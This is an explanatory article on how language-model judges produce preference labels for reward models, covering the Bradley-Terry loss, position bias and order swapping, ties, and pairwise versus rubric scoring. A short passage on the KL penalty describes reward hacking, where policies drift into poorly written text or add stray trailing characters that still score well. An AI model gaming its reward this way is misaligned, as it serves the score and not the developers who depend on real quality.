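# How AI judges produce preference labels for training reward models

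## From a judge's verdict to a reward model

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on information about which responses are good. Much of that information consists of comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such labels to give any single response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. When people supply the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

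Language models now supply many preference labels in place of human annotators. A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to assess responses from other models. The developer must decide how to word the question, which response to show first, whether to ask for reasons, and whether to keep a bare verdict or a probability. These decisions make up a labeling protocol, and although most look minor, they determine what the reward model has to learn from.

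### One pair from start to finish

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from experiments at Google in which the task is to summarize a Reddit post. The poster adopted kittens that had caught a parasite in the agency's foster home, and wants the adoption fee back. Summary 1 includes the agency's disclaimer about vet bills, the fact that the kittens have Giardia, and a question about how to get the fee back. Summary 2 contains only the opening "Adopted kittens have parasite" and a question about reimbursement.

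The judge receives instructions, the post, both summaries and a request to explain which is better. In its written reasoning, or rationale, the judge called Summary 1 "coherent, accurate" and praised its coverage. Lee and colleagues describe the Giardia detail as a hallucination, so "accurate" is doubtful. The judge may still be right to prefer Summary 1, since Summary 2 leaves out so much.

To get a label from this, the researchers add the rationale to the prompt, end the prompt with "Preferred Summary=" and read the probabilities that the judge's next token (a word or piece of a word) is "1" or "2". Suppose these are 0.60 and 0.15, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one. The researchers then swap the summaries, ask again and average the results, because the order can sway a judge. If the summary that scored 0.8 gets 0.7 on the second pass, its average is 0.75. A soft label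 keeps this number, while a hard label keeps only which summary won, so the stored record consists of the post, the winning summary and the losing summary.

Developers then usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs one number. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses this design for a reward model that compares websites. Developers train the model on tens of thousands of stored pairs, sometimes millions, until it tends to score winners higher than losers.

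From then on the judge has no part in the process. The policy writes a fresh summary of some post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, write the quantity that the policy maximizes as the average of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

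Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *r* the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model, normally the model it started as, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the policy can drift into producing badly written text that still scores well, which is known as reward hacking. The penalty does not always prevent it. Lee and colleagues had to strip stray periods and spaces from the ends of their trained policies' summaries, which they suspect were a result of reward hacking.

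### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A label compares two responses, while the reward model scores one at a time. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

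The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If Summary 1 scores 1.2 and Summary 2 scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that Summary 1 wins 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

For hard labels the standard loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner:

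$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

With a difference of 1 in favor of Summary 1, and a label that agrees, the loss is 0.31. Had the label named Summary 2, the loss would be 1.31. Widen the difference to 3 and the two figures become 0.05 and 3.05. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the *losing* response, so a label that confirms a confident prediction changes almost nothing, and a label that contradicts one pulls hard. (Soft labels need a slightly different loss, which weighs both outcomes by their probabilities.)

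The same arithmetic shows the effect of labeling mistakes. Suppose A really is better in many pairs, but the judge mislabels a random 10% of them. The average loss is then lowest where σ equals 0.9, a score difference of about 2.2. At 20%, that difference falls to about 1.4, so A still scores higher, but by less. More labels can make up for much of this random error. Systematic error is worse, because more labels from the same judge don't correct it. If the judge errs mainly when the inferior response is longer, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, and the policy will then learn to write longer responses.

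The model also gives each response a single number, which always puts responses in a consistent order, so it cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such cycles among the ways real preferences depart from the model, along with shifts due to context and framing.

### Where the practice came from

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic used a judge to label which of two responses was less harmful. They gave the judge a conversation, two candidate responses as options (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. They collected 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, then trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

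Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than one that had learned from human labels for both qualities. This result is weaker evidence about the labels than it seems. The judge-labeled policy started from a model already trained on its own revised, less harmful answers, while the human-labeled policy started from a plain pretrained model. The human labels were also collected when workers tended to reward evasive refusals, whereas Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

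Lee and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of reward models trained on human labels and on a judge's labels. They took datasets of response pairs that humans had already labeled and had a judge label the same pairs, then trained one reward model per task on each set of labels. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 Google model. The reward models and policies were all based on the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For the first two, human raters ranked responses from the trained policies against those of the baseline, the same small model before reinforcement learning. For harmless dialogue, they marked each response as harmless or harmful.

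| Policy quality, rated by people | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, wins over baseline | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, wins over baseline | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, harmless responses (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

The small gaps in the unadjusted summarization and helpfulness results are not statistically significant, and in head-to-head comparisons raters split about evenly. Judge labels' lead on harmlessness is significant. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline (about 160 characters against 132), and much of their advantage over it disappears when a statistical model estimates the result at equal length. The two kinds of label remain nearly tied after this adjustment. In summarization, a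 policy trained with both kinds did no better than one trained with human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label costs $0.06 from an AI judge and $0.67 from a human. The first figure uses the GPT-4 prices of the time and assumes two passes over each pair, each with about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. The second multiplies the 304 words an annotator reads by a commercial labeling service's rate of roughly $0.11 per 50 words. Neither figure includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge.

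### How labels are made today

The price gap between human and AI labels has since grown. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, gives 2026 prices of $1 or more for a human label and less than a cent for a judge's. Lambert adds that judges now commonly reason in writing before choosing a response.

In a common recipe, used by Melikidze and colleagues, several different models answer each prompt, a judge grades each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average becomes the winner. Other pipelines also use human annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators verify a small "gold" set, showed examples from it to several judges that labeled more pairs, and then used automatic filtering to reach 26 million pairs. They trained their reward models using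 only the Bradley-Terry loss, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains its policy against one of them. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models use the company's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Some pipelines have no reward model of this kind. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs. Other pipelines train a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses one on the grounds that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. Liu and colleagues report the opposite for their own models on reward model benchmarks, so the question seems unsettled.

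### Three kinds of evidence about a labeling choice

A developer who changes one thing in the protocol, such as asking the judge for a rationale, can look for an effect in three places. Lee and colleagues report a figure for each in their summarization experiment.

Agreement with humans is the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches a human label. This measure takes the fewest resources because it involves no training, so most published comparisons of prompts rely on it. With Lee and colleagues' best prompt, agreement was 78.0%. Earlier researchers had estimated that human annotators of the same dataset agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that their judge does well. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, however, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

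Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were used. Here the model trained on judge labels reached 74.2% and the one trained on human labels 79.3%. This comparison favored the model trained on human labels, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same source. Benchmarks with their own test pairs avoid that problem, but Liu and colleagues found that when scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same.

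Policy quality is how good the trained policy's responses are, as measured by people or a separate evaluation. The 71% and 73% figures are measures of policy quality. It is the outcome developers care about, but it takes by far the most compute to measure because every variant of the protocol needs its own training run. Studies therefore tend to compare a few policies at most, and the training algorithm, drift penalty and stopping point all add variation unrelated to the labels. If another judge rates the policies, it may share the labeling judge's biases and overrate a policy that has learned them. DPO results also measure policy quality, but DPO bypasses the reward model, so they cannot show how a labeling choice affected it.

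Reward model accuracy differed by five points, while policy quality was nearly the same. That is enough reason to treat the two measures separately, even though the general relationship between them is still unclear.

### Why direct judge reward is only indirect evidence

A developer can also skip the labels and the reward model and have the judge score the policy's responses during training. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge grades each response from 1 to 10. They average the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained using a reward model and labels from a judge of the same size.

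Results like these are hard to read as evidence about labels because several things change at once, even though the judge is the same sort of model and the measure is policy quality. The judge compared two responses in the ordinary run but graded a single response in the direct run. A reward model is also trained on responses from earlier models, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses move away from them. A judge that scores every new response has no such training set for the policy to drift away from. Fitting a reward model to thousands of labels together also evens out random error before any score reaches the policy, whereas a judge's error on a particular response goes straight into that response's reward.

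Tied grades matter much less when a judge labels pairs for a reward model than when it rewards the policy directly. Many direct-reward experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to one prompt and rewards each relative to the rest. If the judge gives the whole group the same grade, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts tied rewards separately from the accuracy of the judgments. In labeling, a developer can drop a tied pair, and the trained reward model outputs a continuous number that rarely ties.

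Pairwise comparison can also make training much slower when the judge scores responses during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a response's reward is its average win rate against the others in its group, and training this way took roughly six times as long as with a judge that grades responses one at a time. A developer might well give up pairwise comparison for that reason, but someone who labels a fixed set of pairs once, before training starts, avoids this slowdown.

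## Showing the responses in both orders

A pairwise prompt asks the judge which of two responses is better. Many judges favor a response partly because of its position in the prompt, a tendency known as position bias. The researchers in the kitten example therefore swapped the two summaries and asked again. Asking twice doubles the cost and gives the developer two answers, which often disagree.

### How often the verdict changes

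The usual test is to judge every pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same position both times. A judge that answers "the first one" twice has picked a different response each time. Lee and colleagues ran this test on their Reddit summaries with three sizes of PaLM 2. The Large model picked the same position in 18% of pairs, Small in 21% and Extra-Small in 56%. The judges wrote their rationales without random sampling, so the change of order, not chance, caused these changes of verdict.

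A flip rate alone does not establish a position bias, because a judge that chose at random would also pick the same position in both orders half the time. Its flips would be split evenly between the first and second positions, so the direction of the flips matters too. When PaLM 2 Large flipped, it chose the first summary in 94% of cases, while Small and Extra-Small chose the second in 91% and 99%. Extra-Small therefore chose whichever summary came second in both orders for about 55% of all pairs.

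Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more by content because they are more capable. Newer and much more capable judges still flip, at least on close pairs. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on pairs that contain the same answer and the same advertisement, with the advertisement inserted at different points. Half of the comparisons marked the advertisement as sponsored. The researchers counted any change of verdict after a swap, including a change to or from a tie. These are the results when they asked which version was better overall:

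| Judge | Verdict changed after swap (ad marked / unmarked) | Chose the first version, ties aside (ad marked / unmarked) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% / 23% | 49% / 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% / 23% | 47% / 48% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18% / 26% | 47% / 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% / 27% | 42% / 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% / 33% | 37% / 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% / 43% | 54% / 59% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33% / 42% | 39% / 39% |
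| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40% / 45% | 36% / 37% |

Human annotators chose the first version 51% of the time. Most of the AI judges favored the second, Llama 4 Maverick favored the first, and GPT-5.4 changed its verdict fairly often when the order was swapped but had no clear preference for either position. Its changes could be chance variation, or order effects that favor the first version in some pairs and the second in others. Repeating each comparison several times in the same order would distinguish between these explanations.

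These pairs are much closer than most pairs of chatbot responses, so a labeling pipeline will probably have fewer flips. The flip rate also depends heavily on the question, so a rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. With marked ads, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict in 13% of pairs when asked which version read more smoothly, and in 52% when asked which ad it would be more likely to click.

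Swapping the order also reveals uncertainty that judges rarely report. The prompt told them to answer "Tie" when uncertain, but no judge did so in more than 5% of pairs when judging overall preference.

A developer also can't assume which position a judge will favor. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score pairs of creative writing in both orders, and it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 favored the second version in the advertising test. The tasks are too different to show a trend between model generations, but the contrast is a good reason for developers to measure position bias with their own judge and data.

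### A worked example

The effect of order on a label is easiest to calculate in log-odds. The log-odds of A winning are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to its probability of losing, and the sigmoid function σ converts them back to a probability. Suppose that quality alone gives A log-odds of *d*, and that being shown first adds *b* to a response's log-odds. The judge's log-odds for A are then *d* + *b* when A comes first and *d* − *b* when A comes second.

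Take a close pair with *d* = 0.5 and a judge with *b* = 1. Quality alone would give A a probability of 0.62. With A first, the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. With A second, they are −0.5 and 0.38, so the verdict flips. In a clearer pair with *d* = 2, A wins in both orders, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73. Each remedy makes a different label out of these answers:

| Remedy | Label for A, close pair | Label for A, clear pair |
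|---|---|---|
| (Quality alone) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Ask once, in random order | 0.82 or 0.38 | 0.95 or 0.73 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Discard flipped pairs | no label | A wins |
| Record flipped pairs as ties | 0.5 | A wins |

Any two answers fit this scheme, since *d* is the midpoint of the two log-odds and *b* is half the gap between them. The scheme assumes that *d* reflects quality. But if a judge favors long responses in both orders, that preference is part of *d*, and swapping the order doesn't remove it.

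### Random order

The remedy that needs the fewest judge calls is to query the judge once per pair, with the responses in random order. The judge is as biased as before, but the reward model can't learn the bias because it isn't given the order, and the order no longer correlates with anything in the responses. Randomizing thus turns a possible systematic error in the labels into random error.

If a pipeline always shows the newer model's response first, and the judge tends to favor the first response, the labels will overrate the newer model, and the reward model can learn to reward that model's style. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, measured a similar effect in image generation, using a judge's pairwise verdicts directly as the reward. In one of their setups, which followed another group's published code, the image with the lower number always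 came first. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the first image 62.5% of the time. Within each group of eight images, the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image to 0.376 for the last, although the numbering has nothing to do with quality.

How much random order reduces accuracy depends on the kind of label. With hard labels, any pair whose quality difference is smaller than the position bias, such as the close pair above, would get the wrong winner half the time.

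Showing each pair once, in a random order, works better with soft labels. The same pair gets 0.82 half the time and 0.38 the other half, so its expected label is 0.60, the same as averaging both orders. Over many pairs, these noisier labels push the reward model toward the same scores as averaged ones. A developer with plenty of unlabeled pairs could therefore use the second pass to label a new pair. This follows from the arithmetic alone, and only an experiment could show whether it works in practice.

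### Averaging the two answers

Lee and colleagues average the two probabilities. In terms of *d* and *b*, their label is

$$\frac{\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)}{2} \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sinh d}{2\,(\cosh d + \cosh b)}$$

where sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. The last fraction has the same sign as *d*, so the average always names the response that quality alone would favor. But a larger bias makes the denominator larger, which pulls the label toward one half. In the close pair, a reward model that fitted the label of 0.60 exactly would put the two scores 0.40 apart instead of 0.50. With *b* = 3 the label would be 0.52 and the scores only 0.09 apart.

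A small position bias hardly changes the average over the two orders. In the kitten example, the winning summary got 0.8 in one order and 0.7 in the other, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.27. The average is 0.75, which to two decimal places is the probability that quality alone would give.

Averaging the log-odds removes even this distortion, because *d* + *b* and *d* − *b* average to *d*. Chang and colleagues use a version of this that adds the two log-odds. But one extremely confident answer can outweigh the other. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9999 in one order and 0.1 in the other, averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, but averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.97. I would want to know that a judge's extreme probabilities mean something before relying on this method.

 

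Averaging can improve agreement with humans only in pairs that flip, because it can't change the winner in the others. In a flipped pair, one of the two verdicts matches the human label, so asking once in random order is right half the time. PaLM 2 Large flipped in 18% of pairs. If averaging picked the right winner in 60% of those, overall agreement would rise by 1.8 points, and if it picked the right winner in all of them, agreement would rise by 9. Weak judges have the most to gain. For PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same figures are 5.6 and 28 points.

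People still preferred the policy trained with Extra-Small's averaged labels to the baseline, even though the judge changed its preferred response in more than half of the pairs when the order was swapped. This result alone does not show how much averaging helped.

### Discarding flipped pairs

A stricter approach keeps a pair only if the same response wins in both orders. In the worked example, this keeps pairs whose quality difference is larger than the bias and discards closer ones. It also discards more pairs when the judge is more biased, and would have removed 18%, 21% and 56% of the pairs for the three PaLM 2 judges.

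*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) used this filter to build a reward model for mostly Chinese conversations. The reward model combines several components, each trained on one aspect of quality, such as empathy in roleplay. To label these aspects, Quan asked Ernie Bot to compare each pair of responses in both orders and kept only the pairs for which it chose the same response both times. He considers losing close pairs an advantage because their labels are likely to be noisy.

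Reward model accuracy on roleplay rose from 56% to 68% after Quan added these components. The gain came from the whole design, so it cannot be credited to the filter alone. The separate components reached 80% to 86% on their own aspects, but if the test labels went through the same filter, the hardest pairs were missing from the test as well.

Jia and colleagues applied a stronger condition when they prepared examples for training a generative reward model. They already had a preferred text for each pair, and kept the pair only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose that text in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000 pairs. This condition also removes pairs on which the judge is wrong in both orders, which swapping alone cannot detect, but it requires trusted labels.

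Discarding pairs makes the remaining labels look more accurate, partly because the remaining pairs are easier. It is less clear that this helps the reward model, because a policy's responses to the same prompt often resemble each other, and a reward model trained only on pairs with clear differences may rank them poorly.

### Discarding criteria instead of pairs

A less wasteful option is to have the judge compare responses on separate criteria. In *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), a judge writes criteria for a coding task and compares two programs on each one. The method then swaps the programs, repeats the comparisons and drops any criterion whose verdict changes. A final judge reads the remaining comparisons and picks a winner, so every pair still gets a label.

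Adding this filter raised agreement with humans from 63.6% to 64.6% on 3,785 pairs, a difference of about 38 pairs. It also removed most of the position bias. Before filtering, the program in position A won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and B won 31.5%, a gap of 12.9 points. Afterwards, B led by 1.7 points. Agreement may have improved only slightly because the final judge could already discount some of the unreliable verdicts. The final judge also still reads the programs in a single order.

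Li and colleagues start with 75,177 criterion verdicts and remove 25,464, which should leave 49,713, but they report 55,511 and do not explain the difference. With either count, combining the percentages with the totals suggests that the filter kept a larger share of the verdicts for B (88% to 98%) than of those for A (60% to 67%). The worked example predicts this kind of imbalance. If a judge leans toward the first position, a verdict for the second response has already overcome the bias, and swapping the order can only strengthen that verdict.

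### Ties, and what swapping does for the trained model

Recording a flipped pair as a tie keeps it in the data with a label of 0.5, so the loss is lowest when both responses get the same score. With a bias of *b* = 1 this is a fair approximation, because the probability of preferring A on quality alone is between 0.27 and 0.73 in any flipped pair. With *b* = 3 the range is 0.05 to 0.95, and many of the ties would be wrong.

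The clearest comparison involving a trained reward model comes from robotics. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini text descriptions of two movements by a simulated robot arm and asked which came closer to a goal, such as opening a door. They trained a reward model on the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss and used it to train a policy. Their method discards pairs whose label changes when the order is reversed, which made up 34% to 38% of the total.

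| Task | Label accuracy without the swap check | Label accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Button press | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Door open | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Door unlock | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Handle pull | 61.1% | 67.7% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the task's programmed reward, not with people. Some of the gain probably comes from dropping hard pairs. The two versions also judged different movements, because each policy produced its own. Policies trained without the check succeeded less often, which is more useful evidence. Tu and colleagues also tried labeling flipped pairs 0.5 and found that discarding them worked better, though they give no figures. They report that the judge produced many unfounded labels early in training, when both movements tend to be failures.

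Applying this directly to chatbots would be a stretch, because the reward model scored coordinates instead of text and Tu and colleagues kept retraining it as the policy improved. Better labels alone were also not enough in an earlier trial on the button task. The check raised label accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8% and improved the policy, but the policy didn't learn the task until the researchers added example movements written by the language model.

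Chang and colleagues also found that counting flips as ties discards useful information, this time with direct judge reward. On close pairs of images, their judge's verdict flipped 45% of the time when the order was swapped. They trained the same image generator with three versions of the reward and measured policy quality as the share of prompts on which a separate preference model scored the new image above the original generator's. The share was 62.6% with one fixed order, 63.2% with both orders and flips counted as ties, and 66.4% with the log-odds from both orders added together. Most of the improvement came from keeping the strength of each answer, and asking in the second order added little by itself.

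The advantage of summed log-odds over a single order is statistically significant but not large. Human raters preferred the resulting images in 54.6% of comparisons with the single-order version. They preferred them in 53.1% of comparisons with the version with ties, which is too close to 50% to be conclusive. The second pass was worth the extra compute in this experiment, since the single-order version still did worse when it trained for the same number of GPU-hours.

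## Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

A judge that sees both responses in one prompt can favor one because of its position. Absolute scoring avoids this because the judge grades one response at a time on a fixed scale, and the developer compares the grades afterwards. Melikidze and colleagues used this method with a 1-to-5 scale. But many pairs tie, and the wording of the scale affects the grades.

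### The two prompts

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A short pairwise prompt could read:

> Below are a question and two responses, A and B. Decide which response helps the user more. Consider accuracy, completeness and clarity, and ignore length and order. Answer "A", "B" or "tie".

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a longer prompt of this kind from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, which also asks for a brief explanation before the verdict. A prompt for absolute scoring shows a single response and often includes a rubric, a written description of what each grade means:

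> Below are a question and one response. Grade the response. 5: correct and complete. 4: correct, with a minor omission. 3: missing an important step. 2: contains a serious error. 1: wrong or off topic. Answer with the number only.

Response A tells the user to blot the wine, soak the shirt in cold water and detergent for half an hour, and wash it. Response B gives the same steps without a soaking time, but warns the user to check that the stain is gone before using a dryer, because heat can set it. A judge scoring each response alone gives both a 4, because each leaves out something minor. A pairwise prompt makes the judge compare the two omissions. The judge would probably choose B, since a user can guess a soaking time but may not know about the dryer.

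The two forms also differ in cost. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that the number of judge calls grows in proportion to the number of responses in absolute scoring, and to the square of that number in pairwise comparison. Four responses to a prompt need four grades, but they form six pairs, which need twelve calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid $150 for 24,600 grades from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for verdicts in both orders on 46,500 pairs of the same kind of response. A developer who wants only one pair per prompt saves no calls by grading, because two grades take as many calls as one comparison in both orders.

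### Turning scores into labels

To convert grades into a preference label, the developer subtracts one from the other and compares the difference with a threshold *t*:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } s_A - s_B > t \\ B & \text{if } s_A - s_B < -t \\ \text{tie} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *t* = 0, any difference produces a winner. A higher threshold reduces wrong labels caused by noise. Suppose scores can take any value and each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If A is truly half a point better, it still gets the lower score 24% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 reduces wrong labels to 8%, but it also reduces correct labels from 76% to 50% and makes the remaining 42% of pairs ties.

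Even with a threshold of zero, ties are common on a short scale. If two grades are independent and the judge gives grade *k* with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, the chance of a tie is the sum of the squares of these probabilities. A judge that uses all grades on a five-point scale equally often would tie 20% of pairs. One that gives 60% of responses a 4, 30% a 5 and 10% a 3 would tie 46%. The real figure would probably be higher, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Judges do bunch their grades like this. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo graded responses from 1 to 7 and gave most of them a 5 or 6, and fewer than 5% a 7.

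Bansal and colleagues also compared the labels implied by these grades with the same judge's pairwise verdicts. The two disagreed on 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs. A tie in one format and a winner in the other counted as a disagreement, so the bunched grades probably explain much of the disagreement. Human annotators' grades and pairwise verdicts disagreed at a similar rate, on 58% of 500 pairs.

The developer can drop tied pairs, record them as 0.5, or send only those pairs to a pairwise prompt. Leaving the choice to a default in the code is riskier. In *UniSRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade pairs of speech recordings from 0 to 10 on four aspects, then added up the grades. Under their published rule, recording A wins if its total is higher and recording B wins otherwise, so B wins every tie. The resulting errors are random only if the recordings are in random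 order.

A judge can also grade more leniently on some prompts than on others, so that a 4 on one prompt means what a 3 means on another. Subtracting one response's grade from the other's removes most of this problem, because both responses answer the same prompt and any leniency raises both grades equally. The problem returns if a developer compares grades from different versions of the judge or trains the reward model to predict the grades themselves.

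### Circular verdicts and the effect of context

Pairwise verdicts can form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which can't happen when each response gets its own score. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested for cycles on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several responses to each prompt. Cycles appeared in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with the 70B version. A judge that flipped a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of responses.

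If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model trained on all three labels fits them best by scoring the responses equally, which is reasonable if they are about equally good. But many pipelines label only one pair per prompt, so the cycle goes unnoticed and the reward model is trained on one of the three verdicts as if it were reliable.

A verdict can also depend on which other responses the judge sees. When Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 judges to rank three responses, replacing the third reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. In a pair, a decent response may look excellent beside a poor one. This contrast effect exaggerates the gap without changing the winner, so it should distort soft labels more than hard ones. Close pairs are more of a concern, because a difference unrelated to quality can decide the verdict.

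### Distracting features

Tripathi and colleagues tested this with responses from MT-Bench. They recorded which response a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses directly, and in about 9% when they scored each one alone. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the four judges, Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave similar results.

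The lower figure alone does not show that absolute scoring is better, because a judge that gave every response a 4 would never change its preference but would be useless. MT-Bench also has no objective record of which response was better, so some of the rewrites may have been real improvements.

A second experiment addresses both objections. The researchers wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs. They paired a response that followed all three with one that broke one, two or three of them. Pairwise comparison and absolute scoring both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of absolute scoring hardly changed.

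The researchers also gave the judges pairs in which both responses followed every instruction but one had a distracting style. Absolute scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. (The researchers describe the scores as probability-weighted averages, which would almost never be exactly equal, so they presumably rounded them.) The difference in tie rates matters a lot for labeling because a developer can drop ties, but labels that favor the assertive response whenever quality is equal contain a systematic error.

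These results cover only judges, because Tripathi and colleagues trained no reward models. Formatting instructions also suit absolute scoring unusually well, because the judge can check each one without seeing another response. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for instruction following and correctness, but the evidence for it is weaker where quality is a matter of taste.

### One grade, several grades or a checklist

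The prompt for the wine question requires a single overall grade. This is the simplest kind of absolute scoring, but the judge must decide how much accuracy matters compared with clarity, and only five grades are possible.

A developer can instead ask the judge to grade several aspects of a response, then average the grades. Four grades from 1 to 5 have 17 possible averages, so ties are rarer than with a single grade, and unrelated errors in the grades partly cancel. But the average can hide a serious fault. A response with a 2 for truthfulness and a 5 for each of three other aspects averages 4.25 and beats a response with a 4 for everything. Some aspects don't belong in the average. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left out verbosity when averaging the grades in HelpSteer, a human-labeled dataset, presumably because a more verbose response is not necessarily better.

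The remaining option is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria with weights. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the score of response *y* to prompt *q* as

$$R(q,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, z_j(q,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. In one of their datasets, each prompt has two mandatory criteria with a weight of 3 and four softer ones with a weight of 1. A response that meets both mandatory criteria and two softer ones scores 8/10. One that misses a mandatory criterion but meets all four softer ones scores 7/10 and loses, even though it meets more criteria.

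Some rubrics contain criteria with negative weights for mistakes, such as recommending an unsafe chemical. Xie and colleagues reword these criteria so that a response meets them by avoiding the mistake, and make the weights positive. This adds the same constant to both responses' weighted sums, so the winner of each pair stays the same, but every score now falls between 0 and 1.

They also argue that criterion labels contain more information than pairwise labels. A developer can use the criterion labels for two responses to compute which one scores higher, but can't work out from a pairwise label which criteria each response met. The developer can also change the criteria's weights later and recompute every preference label without running the judge again.

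The argument is correct, but it only shows that the developer can recover the preference that the rubric implies. A person or a pairwise judge may prefer the other response for a reason that the rubric omits. When the scores are equal, there is no preference to recover, and this happens often with checklists because very different responses can earn the same total. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports ties in 140 of 488 pairs on one instruction-following benchmark and 115 of 444 on another. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers settled 98 and 68 of these ties correctly, respectively.

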